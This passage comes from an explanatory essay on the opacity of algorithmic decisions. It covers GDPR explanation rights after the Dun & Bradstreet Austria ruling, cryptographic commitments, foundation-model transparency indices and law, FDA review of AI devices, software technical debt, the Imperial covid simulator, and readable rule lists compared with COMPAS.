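European law takes that decision away from the company. The leading judgment is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (then Bisnode) had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. It also sent her information, including a score, that suggested her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

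The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a purely automated decision significantly affects them. The court read this as a right to an explanation, in a form the person can understand, of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. Sending CK a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it. For a credit profile, it may be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result, for example that CK would have got the contract if she had moved house less often. If the agency had used a different profile from the one it showed her, it also had to explain the difference.

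An explanation this short is easy to understand but hard to check. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to have the formula, the value the agency gave her on each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. He also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could compare. The agency claimed a trade secret, and the list would have exposed other people's data. The judgment deals with both problems in the same way, and the whole procedure now goes roughly as follows:

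1. The person asks the company for an explanation.
2. If the answer is missing or too thin, she can complain to the data protection authority, which can demand all the information it needs and whose staff owe a duty of professional secrecy.
3. If the company says that the explanation contains a trade secret or someone else's data, it must give the disputed material to the authority or a court.
4. The authority or court weighs her need to understand and contest the decision against the harm of disclosure. It can order full or partial disclosure, and should where possible choose a form that protects the secret. It may not simply refuse her everything.
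5. If the company still does not comply, she has to get the order enforced.

An Austrian law generally ruled out access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held this incompatible with the GDPR because a country can't fix in advance the outcome of weighing a trade secret against the right of access. The court did not specify how much weight a given secret should get, so two authorities could reach different answers on the same formula.

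Loss of investment is a fair objection to publication. A competitor who learned the formula could copy it without paying for the research, and any applicant who received it could pass it on. But the objection does not apply to step 3, because an official with a duty of secrecy is not a competitor. The privacy objection does not apply there either. CK had no general claim to a year of other people's scores, but an authority could use the list to check hers.

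The last step is the weak one. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and its decision was final. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the agency had told her enough, although the agency had told her nothing new since the ruling. She had to sue again, which few people would do over a phone contract, and the judgment from Luxembourg came more than five years after the ruling she had won.

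### What each recipient can find out

Disclosure to one person doesn't replace disclosure to another, because they can use the same information for different things.

| Who receives the information | What they can usually find out | What they usually cannot |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Whether the published rule is reasonable | Whether the operator followed it in a given case |
| The affected person | Which of her data counted, and what would have changed the result | Whether others in her position got the same result |
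| An auditor or regulator | Whether the rule works as claimed, across all cases and groups | Whether the facts on file about a given person are true |
| A court, under seal | Whether a claim of secrecy is sound, and what happened in the case before it | Patterns across cases that nobody has brought to it |

The affected person is often the only one who can spot a wrong address or a debt that belongs to a cousin. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited an earlier ruling that nobody is better placed than the defendant to correct the report on him. An auditor's finding that a model is sound therefore doesn't replace the applicant's own check of her data. But CK could have understood her own score perfectly and still not known whether the agency rated women lower than men.

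Courts can let people other than the judge see a document under seal. In lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, EU law lets courts restrict a document to a few people, who must include at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers. The Vienna court had this rule in mind when it asked its questions in CK's case. A Wisconsin judge could have used a similar arrangement to let Loomis's expert see the COMPAS calculation without showing it to Northpointe's competitors.

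Another objection to publishing rules is that people will game them, as fraudsters would if a bank published its fraud filter. How serious this is depends on what the rule rewards. If a credit score rewards people for paying off old debts, and they respond by doing so, the lender has little reason to object. COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, which a defendant can't change by learning how much it counts. A bank has good reason to keep its fraud filter secret from the public, but not from an auditor who keeps the rules confidential.

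### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

An applicant may worry only that the bank applies one rule to her and another to its friends. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) shows how a bank could prove that it applies the same rule to everyone, without revealing the rule or asking anyone to trust an auditor. The method combines two cryptographic tools. A *commitment*, like a sealed envelope, hides its contents and stops the sender from changing them later. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

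Before it makes any decisions, the bank publishes a commitment $C$ to its rule $k$, made with a secret random number $r$. When it gives an applicant with data $x$ a score $s$, it also gives her a proof of the statement

$$\text{there are a } k \text{ and an } r \text{ such that } C = \mathrm{Com}(k, r) \text{ and } s = f_k(x),$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the score that the rule $k$ gives to the data $x$. Everyone checks their proof against the same published $C$, so the bank can't use a second rule for anyone.

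A small points table shows how it is possible to check a hidden rule at all. Suppose that the bank gives 3 points for a steady job and 5 for having missed no payments. It picks a secret random number for each criterion, say 4 and 2. For each criterion it multiplies 2 to the power of the points by 3 to the power of the random number, divides by 23, and publishes the remainder:

$$2^3 \times 3^4 = 648 \;\rightarrow\; 4, \qquad 2^5 \times 3^2 = 288 \;\rightarrow\; 12.$$

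An applicant who meets both criteria learns her total, 8, and the sum of the random numbers, 6. She multiplies the two published numbers, $4 \times 12 = 48$, which leaves a remainder of 2. She then calculates $2^8 \times 3^6 = 186{,}624$, which also leaves 2. The results match because multiplying powers adds their exponents. If the bank had told her the total was 7 and the sum of the random numbers was still 6, she would have got a remainder of 1 and known that something was wrong. She still can't tell how her 8 points are divided, because a table with 6 points for the job and 2 for the payments, and random numbers 5 and 1, would have produced the same published numbers.

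With numbers this small, the bank could easily find a false total or a second table that passes the check. Real schemes use numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find either at that size. A zero-knowledge proof extends the check to rules that aren't simple sums, and it doesn't even reveal the sum of the random numbers.

Such proofs would have helped CK. If the agency had had to attach one to every score, it could not have sent her and the phone operator different results without revealing that the rule or the data had changed. But a proof doesn't show whether the rule is fair or the data are accurate. A table that took 5 points off every woman would pass, as would a correct calculation from a wrong address. To find either problem, someone still has to read the rule or check the data, though the commitment at least assures an auditor that the rule they read is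 the one the bank used.

A proof also cannot hide what applicants can work out from their scores. An applicant who meets only the first criterion learns that it is worth 3 points, and if enough applicants compare their scores, they can reconstruct the table. Explanations of the kind CK won would speed this up, since each one shows how much some change would have mattered. A company with a simple model may therefore be unable to keep it secret for long if it explains its decisions to customers.

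### What AI developers have to disclose

Developers of large general-purpose models, also called foundation models, withhold other information, such as what data they trained a model on, how much computing they used and the results of their safety tests. The EU's AI Act (2024) requires them to give the public a summary of the training data and to give companies that build on a model the information they need to use it properly. Regulators can ask for the full technical documentation. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

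In the United States, the main duties come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety framework, report on each new frontier model at release, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq (2026). The Californian law lets developers redact trade secrets and security details. A developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. The developer therefore makes the first decision about its own secrets, which the Luxembourg judgment does not let a credit agency do.

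Security is a better reason for secrecy here than it was for COMPAS. Publishing exactly how a filter against bioweapons questions works would help people get round it, and stolen weights cannot be taken back. Unlike the other objections, this one has some force against auditors too, since each new person with access might leak information or have a laptop hacked. But that is mainly a reason to control how auditors work, and it doesn't justify keeping them out. They could, for example, examine the model on the developer's premises and take no copies.

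In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI (2026) reported. An evaluator who receives a finished model from the developer can test only that model. One who works inside the company might also see the training records and failed tests, and could ask about things the developer had not thought to send. How much outsiders would learn depends on whether the evaluators may publish findings that the company dislikes. No law obliges either company to keep its promise, so either could withdraw access when it had something to hide.

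### How much developers withhold

The best available measure of public disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced since 2023. The latest edition is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). Exame was still reporting its figures in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (13 October 2026).

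Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover what went into each company's flagship model (data, labour, computing), the model itself, and what happens after release. The researchers define in advance what a company must disclose to get each point. They contacted 23 companies in 2025. Seven of the 13 they scored submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six by hand, using an AI agent to look for documents they had missed. The models included OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, which newer models have since overtaken.

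| Edition | Companies scored | Where the information came from | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Companies' own reports | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven company reports, six by the researchers | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a really bad score but have little reason to aim for a good one. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use their models, and how those models affect the economy.

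Growing secrecy explains only part of the fall from 58 to 41. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers replaced some indicators and made others harder to satisfy. The set of companies also changed, and only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. But some of the decline does reflect less disclosure. AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, as Stanford University (2025) noted, and Google published its report for Gemini 2.5 late.

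The 2024 edition provides the better evidence that much of this opacity is removable. When the researchers asked companies for reports, the companies released information they had never made public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. They evidently already had this information. IBM disclosed six things in 2025 that no other company did, so a company can disclose them and stay in business. Its competitors might still be harmed by doing the same. IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may pay for openness, and a developer that fears copyright lawsuits has a strong reason not to list its training data. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

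Releasing a model's weights does not end the secrecy either. The five developers in the index that release weights score higher on average than the eight that don't, but DeepSeek scored only 32 and Alibaba 26. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it had no obvious reason to make them look bad.

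A company gets no point on the index for a figure it withholds or has never worked out, so a low score does not always mean that it is hiding something. A developer probably knows how much computing it paid for, but it may have no idea how its model has affected the economy. A law requiring it to disclose that effect would first have to make it find out.

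## Opacity caused by missing skill, staff or sound engineering

People can have full access to a system and still not understand it. An applicant may have the whole model but lack the skill to read it, an agency may have the files but no staff free to examine them, or programmers may have written the system so badly that even an expert can't follow it. Training, more staff and better programming can remove much of this opacity. The limits of better programming are disputed, because some philosophers think large simulations would be opaque however well people wrote them.

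### Who has to acquire the skill

Teaching people to read code and statistics is the obvious remedy for what Burrell calls technical illiteracy, but teaching every affected person would waste a lot of time. Suppose a bank scores a million applicants, and learning enough to judge the model takes 100 hours. Teaching all of them would take 100 million hours, while a single trained auditor could tell them all whether the model treats women and men alike. People rely on experts in much the same way for tax law and medicine.

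Sharing an expert works less well for questions about one person's case, because someone has to be paid to review each file. Disclosure of the COMPAS calculation would have helped Loomis, who had an expert witness. A defendant who couldn't afford one would have needed legal aid as well as disclosure, because he could not have understood the document on his own.

Mann and colleagues count dependence on other people's expertise as a source of opacity because anyone who relies on an adviser also has to judge the adviser. But judging an adviser takes much less skill than reading the model. The applicant can ask who pays the adviser, get a second opinion, and ask follow-up questions to see whether the answers still make sense.

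Some questions aren't for experts to settle. *Software Engineering Standards for Epidemiological Modeling*, a case study of a covid-19 simulator, points out that knowing epidemiology does not make someone an authority on what a society should value. An epidemiologist may be able to estimate how many lives closing schools would save, but not whether that is worth the harm to children's education. If modellers have already made such a choice, for example by leaving some measures out of the simulation, they need to say so in language that other people can follow. British government guidance, quoted in the case study, asks scientific advisory committees to write accessibly and to consider a separate lay summary for technical matters. A bank could similarly state how many reliable borrowers it is prepared to turn away to avoid one default, so that applicants could argue about that choice without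 knowing any statistics.

### Too few reviewers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has skilled reviewers and the power to see manufacturers' evidence, but it may not have enough people. Rost's figure of more than 1,250 authorised AI devices dates from early 2025. The FDA's list now contains 1,614, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) traces that count to the update of 4 September 2026, which covers decisions up to 29 June. The total was 1,247 in July 2025, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, so the list grew by nearly 30% in about fourteen months. The new figure is probably still too low, because the FDA finds devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in their public summaries and classifications. The FDA's *Artificial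 Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* says that the list is not comprehensive.

These 1,614 devices are not waiting in a queue, since each has already passed a review. The strain comes from assessing new devices while keeping an eye on the old ones. By Mesko's count, the FDA authorised 235 AI devices in 2024 and 335 in 2025. Rost also cites workforce cuts of about 15%. If the teams that review AI devices shrank by that much, the number of authorisations per reviewer would have changed by a factor of

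$$\frac{335 / 235}{0.85} \approx 1.68,$$

or about two-thirds more work for each person. This is only a rough illustration, because the cuts may not have fallen evenly and some devices take far longer to review than others.

The FDA has ways of saving time. It authorised 1,553 of the devices through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, without needing new clinical trials. The agency can also approve a plan that describes in advance which updates the manufacturer may make and under what conditions the agency must review the device again, so reviewers don't have to examine every new version. Rost considers these plans the best feature of the system, but finds monitoring after authorisation weaker than the review before it, because the agency then depends largely on manufacturers to report their own problems.

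Rost attributes the strain to funding, which Congress could increase, but more reviewers could still review only the evidence that exists. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and a database of medical papers for studies of the devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, and only three had evaluations of outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. The search could have missed studies published elsewhere, but probably not enough to change the conclusion that few devices have been tested this way. Finding out whether an untested device helps patients requires a trial, and Lunde thinks manufacturers have little financial reason to run one while the equivalence route lets them avoid it.

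A hospital that wants to buy one of these devices may also lack evidence that the FDA has, because the public summaries leave out most of what manufacturers may submit to the agency. Hiring more FDA staff would not give the hospital that evidence.

### Whether bad programming is to blame

More reviewers will help only if they can find their way around the program. When they can't, the fault lies with the developers and not with the limits of the human mind, argues Newman (2015), in *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*. He is replying to Humphreys and others who regard simulations as essentially opaque. His argument goes roughly as follows:

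1. These philosophers say that simulations are opaque because of what human beings are like.
2. The opacity that people actually encounter in simulations comes from poor software engineering.
3. Poor engineering creates *technical debt*: developers save work early on and pay for it later in errors and upkeep.
4. Developers can avoid this debt by following good practice.
5. So the opacity is not essential.

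The most important good practice here is modularity. Developers divide a program into parts, or modules, that affect one another only through a few defined inputs and outputs, so that people can understand and test each part separately. Take the earlier example of a program with 300 independent yes-or-no branches and about $2 \times 10^{90}$ possible paths. If its developers can divide it into 30 independent modules with ten branches each, a tester needs to try only

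$$30 \times 2^{10} = 30{,}720$$

paths. The tester also has to check that the modules pass each other the right data, but this is a manageable job. Most of the saving disappears if the modules affect each other in ways that nobody has written down.

The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg think this has happened to climate models. They call the models "analytically impenetrable", in a passage quoted by Newman (2015), in *Data Quality Implications of Scientific Software Complexity*, because scientists can't trace a model's successes and failures to particular assumptions inside it. The model then has to stand or fall as a whole. Lenhard and Winsberg blame three features of the way scientists build complex models:

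- *fuzzy modularity*, where modules for different parts of the climate interact so constantly that nobody can separate them cleanly;
- *kludging*, or adding botched-together pieces of code that nobody fully understands;
- *generative entrenchment*, where a model inherits features from older models that are hard to change.

Suppose a model's ocean module releases too little heat. To save an afternoon before a deadline, a programmer multiplies the heat by 1.07, and the model's temperatures now match the observations. Years later a colleague corrects the original error in the ocean module, but the model gets worse because the multiplier is still there. Colleagues who don't know about it may lose weeks looking for the cause, or conclude that the correction was a mistake and undo it.

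Newman cites a study by Li and colleagues of a large commercial system that went through six releases in 17 years. Faults that spanned several components took more than 20 times as many changes to fix as faults in a single component, and were six to eight times as likely to survive into the next release. About 80% of these multi-component faults were in 20% of the components. *Software Engineering Standards for Epidemiological Modeling* reports that a typical error costs 20 times as much to fix after release as during specification in small projects, and 100 times as much in large ones. These estimates rest on research from the 1970s and early 1980s, so the exact ratios may be out of date. Both sets of figures are good evidence that technical debt is expensive, but they don't show that a competent team can always avoid it, which the fourth step of Newman's argument requires.

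Lenhard's later work treats the erosion of modularity as a tendency, not a necessity. This is a concession to Newman, since developers can resist a tendency. But it also suggests that the problem is more than negligence. Scientists adjust a whole model until it fits the data, and an adjustment in one module can compensate for a fault in another. Keeping the modules separate therefore takes continual effort, which a research group may have no budget for.

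Fuzzy modularity is the hardest part of the problem for Newman. Real oceans and atmospheres interact continually, so a model that separated them too neatly might be easier to test but less realistic. Newman has some sympathy with modellers, though he says the realism may make their data less reliable. If a cleaner structure made the forecasts worse, the opacity would not count as fully removable.

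### Well-written programs that are too long to check

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, find Newman's concerns reasonable but reject his conclusion. They argue that good engineering also produces opacity, because engineers deliberately hide details, as in the ready-made integration function that misled Creel's programmer.

This objection is not very strong, because someone who needs the details can often open the module or read its documentation. Durán and Formanek accept that a person who knows how a half-adder works (a circuit that adds two binary digits) may rely on its result without going through the workings every time. Hidden details make a program opaque mainly to people who have never had access to them, which is a problem of secrecy, or who have never learned them, which is a problem of skill.

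Durán and Formanek make a much better point about length. They say that a person can survey a justification only if she can check all of it in the time she has, and most simulations have far too many steps. Dividing a program into modules makes the code easier to read but doesn't reduce the number of steps the computer carries out. A tidy program of a thousand lines might perform a billion multiplications, which would take one person about 95 years to check by the earlier estimate. They conclude that people must instead trust the results because the process is reliable.

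Both sides are partly right, because they are mostly asking different questions. Newman asks whether people can find and correct the errors in a program, which good engineering makes much easier. A tester who sees a wrong temperature can check the ocean module alone, without repeating the whole simulation. Durán and Formanek ask whether anyone can check every step that led to a result, and for a long simulation nobody can, however clean the code is. They quote Newman's claim that "well architected software is not epistemically opaque", which is too strong if it means opaque in Humphreys's sense, because someone could understand every module and still not know all the steps in a particular run.

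Newman's argument works better against Lenhard and Winsberg than against Humphreys. It also gives regulators a good reason to doubt a developer who says a program is too complex to debug. They should ask to see the program's modules, tests and documentation before accepting that nobody could do better.

### The Imperial College covid-19 simulator

In March 2020 a simulator from Imperial College London predicted about half a million covid-19 deaths in the UK, and 2 million in the US, if governments did nothing. Its results strongly influenced the British government. *Software Engineering Standards for Epidemiological Modeling* compares the simulator's public code with an international software standard, in the strict form meant for systems such as aircraft controls. The review ran between late March and late May 2020 and covered the software but not the epidemiology.

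The simulator is an elaborate relative of the SIR model, which divides a population of $N$ people into those who are susceptible ($S$), infected ($I$) and recovered ($R$). In its simplest form, the whole SIR model is

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{\beta S I}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\beta S I}{N} - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I,$$

where $\beta$ is how fast the infection spreads and $\gamma$ is how fast people recover. Anyone with some calculus can follow this, but it can't tell a government what would happen if it closed the schools in one region for six weeks. Imperial's program tried to answer such questions, and to do so it needed 40 to 50 items of data, including regional boundaries, population figures, and the types and dates of interventions.

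The code appears to descend from a program that a single developer wrote in the early 2000s. By 2020 it had about 11,000 statements in some 30 files, with half of the statements in one file. About half of the code scored extremely high on McCabe complexity, which for a single routine is the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. Most of this complexity came from nested if-then conditions, so a reader had to remember a long chain of conditions to know what a given line would do. According to the case study, arguably only the people who wrote the code could use it reliably.

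| What the case study found | Where the opacity came from | Could better practice remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deeply nested conditions, mostly in the main routine | Engineering | Yes, by splitting the routine up |
| Almost no checks for implausible input data | Engineering | Yes, by adding the checks |
| No public specification, design documents, test plan or test report | Engineering or secrecy | Yes, by writing or publishing them |
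| Public code that differed from the version behind the team's main report | Record-keeping and disclosure | Yes, if the team kept the original |
| 40 to 50 inputs | The purpose of the model | Only partly |

The documents may be missing because the team never wrote them, or because it wrote them and did not publish them. No law required it to publish them. The published code could not replace them, because code shows what a program does, and a reader also needs to know what its developers meant it to do to recognise a mistake.

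By September 2020 the team was improving the code in ways that broadly followed at least some of the standard, but it had not yet dealt with the most complex part. It was changing only about 5% of the statements a year, which is typical of minor repairs. It also seemed to be moving the program from C++ to R, but had not publicly explained how it would check that the two versions agreed. Rewriting a program can make it easier to read, but it can also introduce new errors or quietly remove old ones that affected the published results.

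Stephen Eglen ran the public code on two other computer systems and reproduced some of the tables in the team's main report. This showed that other people could run the program and get the same figures, but not that the figures were correct, because a program that counted every death twice would do so on any computer.

Cleaner code would have let outsiders find where the program used, for example, an estimate of the effect of closing schools on infections, but they would still have needed evidence about schools and the disease to judge whether the estimate was right. The case study also does not show that the prediction of half a million deaths was wrong. It cites research suggesting that software written outside such standards has at least ten times as many errors, but it did not count the errors in Imperial's program or measure their effect on the forecasts.

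Bringing the simulator's 11,000 statements up to standard would have required around 2,200 pages of design documents, by the case study's rule of thumb that a page of code holds about 50 statements and needs about ten pages of documents. Imperial could hardly have written those in March 2020 while governments waited for an answer, but it could have written them over the previous decade if a funder had paid for the work. The case study recommends that funders require this work for epidemiological models that directly affect policy, and acknowledges that it would make the models more expensive. Software that scientists use only for their own research could follow looser rules, because the standard allows less formality where less is at stake.

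## Replacing an opaque model with a readable one

Better programming can clean up code that people wrote, but not the weights of a trained network, which are learned from data. A bank can still choose whether to use a network to predict loan repayment. If a table of points would predict repayment just as well, the opacity comes from the bank's choice, and the bank can remove it by switching to the table.

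### The argument against explaining opaque models

Many institutions keep the opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this is usually a mistake. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A post-hoc explanation cannot match the model it explains in every case.
2. When the data form a table of meaningful facts, such as age, income and past debts, a readable model can usually predict about as well as an opaque one.
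3. In high-stakes decisions, a misleading explanation or an unnoticed flaw does more harm than the extra work of building a readable model.
4. So people who make such decisions should use a readable model instead of explaining an opaque one.

If an explanation agreed with the bank's model in every case, the bank could use the explanation instead and would never have needed an opaque model. If the explanation agrees 90% of the time, it is wrong for one applicant in ten, and an applicant can't tell whether it is wrong for her.

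An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions from race. A defendant might then read that he was predicted to be arrested because he is black, although the original model does not use race as an input. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race. Explanations of image classifiers often just highlight the parts of a picture that affected the output. In one of her examples, the highlighted parts look much the same whether they are meant to explain why a photo might show a husky or why it might show a flute.

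Rudin's argument rules out a perfect substitute for the model, but a statement about a single case can still be exactly true. If a bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt, it can confirm this by running the model again. Rudin replies that such statements don't help people who have to combine a score with facts the model leaves out. She says COMPAS, for example, ignores the seriousness of the current crime. A judge who could read the model would see this and allow for it, but a judge who knows only that fewer arrests would have lowered the score might count the crime twice or not at all. An explanation may therefore be enough for the applicant but not for the person making the decision.

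### A rule list for predicting reoffending

The best-known evidence that readable models can match opaque ones comes from COMPAS. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, presented CORELS, an algorithm that searches for short lists of if-then rules. Rudin is one of the authors. From records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced this list, which predicts whether someone will face a new criminal charge within two years:

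1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

Suppose a defendant, Daniel, is 22 and has two prior offences. He is too old for the first rule, but the second applies, so the prediction is yes and the remaining rules don't matter. If he had one prior offence, or were 24, the prediction would be no. Daniel can work this out himself, check that his file has his age and record right, and ask why being two years older would change the prediction.

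The list also shows how it uses a defendant's sex. In Loomis's case, the two sides could not agree on how COMPAS used it. Under the list, being male counts against people aged 18 to 20 and makes no difference for anyone else. If neither has a record, a 19-year-old man gets a yes and a woman of the same age gets a no. Many people would find this unfair, and they can argue about it because they can see the rule.

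To find a list, CORELS minimises

$$\frac{\text{number of wrong predictions}}{\text{number of people}} + \lambda K,$$

where $K$ is the number of rules before the final "otherwise" and $\lambda$ is a penalty for each one. In the comparison with COMPAS, $\lambda$ was 0.005. An extra rule therefore had to cut the error by at least half a percentage point, or about 31 of the roughly 6,200 people in the training data. Trying every possible list would take far too long. For each unfinished list, the algorithm works out the best result that any way of finishing it could achieve, and drops the list if it already has a better one. When there is nothing left to try, it has proved that no other list built from the same conditions has a lower total on the training data.

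When a readable model does badly, its developers usually can't tell whether the cause is the readability requirement or a poor search for a better model. The CORELS proof rules out a poor search, at least for rule lists made from the conditions its users supplied.

Angelino and colleagues used 6,907 of the 7,214 records, leaving out people with missing data. They divided the records into ten parts, then built ten lists, each from nine parts, and tested each list on the remaining part. The lists differed slightly, mostly in their age bands. On average they were right in 66.5% of the test cases, and COMPAS was right in 66.0%, counting a medium or high score as a yes. Accuracy varied by nearly two points from one part to another, so a half-point difference is too small to mean anything.

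COMPAS is a convenient comparison, but it isn't a complicated model. Rudin says that experts designed it by hand and that people could probably read it if its owner published it. The result shows that a secret tool with many more inputs was no more accurate than three rules, but not that complex learned models have no advantage. Angelino and colleagues provide more relevant evidence on that question, because they found their rule lists about as accurate as random forests.

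The rule lists were no fairer than COMPAS either. Both wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black defendants than for white ones. The rules, which use age and past crimes, suggest why. The black defendants in the data tended to be younger and averaged 4.4 past crimes, against 2.6 for white defendants. A court could read the list and decide whether using those facts was acceptable, but with only the scores it would have to guess which facts were responsible.

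### COMPAS against untrained people

In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) tested whether COMPAS predicts reoffending better than untrained people. They drew 1,000 defendants from the same Broward County data and paid 400 online workers to make predictions. Each worker read 50 short descriptions and was told after each prediction whether it was right. According to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), the workers saw seven facts about each defendant, while COMPAS uses 137. Twenty workers judged each defendant, and their majority prediction was right 67% of the time, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS. A formula that used only age and the number of prior convictions also matched COMPAS's accuracy.

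Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. They also fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each fact by a weight, adds the results and turns the total into a probability. People can read such a formula when it uses only a few facts.

| Who or what predicts | Facts used | Accuracy | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
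| Rule lists | Age, sex, prior offences | 66.5% | Angelino and colleagues |
| COMPAS | 137 | 65.2% | Dressel and Farid |
| One untrained worker, on average | 7 | 62% | Dressel and Farid |
| Majority of 20 untrained workers | 7 | 67% | Dressel and Farid |
| Logistic regression | The same facts as the workers | 68% | Lin and colleagues |

The finding newspapers reported, that software predicts crime no better than people do, depends on the conditions of the experiment. In the Broward County data about half the defendants reoffended, and the workers got immediate feedback, which judges don't get. Lin and colleagues also tested people on violent crime, which only 11% of defendants went on to commit. Without feedback the participants were right 60% of the time, while COMPAS and the logistic regression were right 89% of the time. But predicting that nobody would commit a violent crime would also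 be right 89% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure here.

Comparing how well each method ranks people by risk is more useful. Lin and colleagues gave participants fuller descriptions of defendants from another set of records. The half that participants considered riskiest contained 58% of those who reoffended, while a random half would have contained about 50%. The riskiest half according to an established checklist contained 74%, and the riskiest half according to the logistic regression contained 80%.

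Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reanalysed the original data using probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Courts need predicted probabilities to match actual rates, so that about 30 in every 100 people with a predicted risk of 30% go on to reoffend. The share of the 20 workers who predicted reoffending was a poor guide to the actual risk, because the workers agreed with one another too often. Logistic regression did much better, and a more complex method did slightly better still.

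These results support replacing COMPAS with a logistic regression, but not with a crowd. A vote by twenty strangers is also opaque, because nobody can say how much weight they gave to the defendant's age. The regression is readable and at least as accurate as the crowd.

### Why many models fit equally well

The majority verdict and COMPAS were about equally accurate, but they agreed on only 69.2% of the defendants. It follows that both were right about 507 people and both wrong about 185, while the workers alone were right about 163 and COMPAS alone about 145. So for 308 people in 1,000, the prediction depended on which method the court used.

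Rudin uses the term *Rashomon set*, after a film whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime, for all the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. If $f^*$ is the best model and $\varepsilon$ is a small margin, the set is

$$\{\, f : \mathrm{error}(f) \le \mathrm{error}(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\}.$$

Such sets are often large because the facts in a table overlap. Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 borrowers, and 950 of them either missed a payment last year and are overdrawn now, or neither missed a payment nor are overdrawn. Refusing everyone who missed a payment and refusing everyone who is overdrawn would lead to different decisions for only 50 people. The accuracy of these two rules can differ by at most five percentage points and may not differ at all. If the bank had ten such pairs of nearly interchangeable facts, it could choose one from each pair and build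 $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ models that might all perform about equally well. With only 1,000 borrowers to test them on, it couldn't reliably tell which was best.

Rudin argues that if there are many varied good models, a simple model can probably approximate some of them well, so at least one good model is probably readable. She doesn't present this as proven, and having many good models isn't enough by itself, because all of them could be opaque. Her argument is most convincing when the outcome depends heavily on things nobody recorded. For example, age and criminal history leave so much about reoffending undetermined that a complicated model has little extra detail to use. The argument is less convincing for photographs, where the pixels usually determine whether the picture shows a husky.

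By the same argument, Daniel has reason to complain about a readable model. Another list might be just as accurate overall but predict that he won't reoffend, and he couldn't learn that from the list the court chose. Angelino and colleagues also warn that their lists predict crime without explaining what causes it.

### Whether readability costs accuracy

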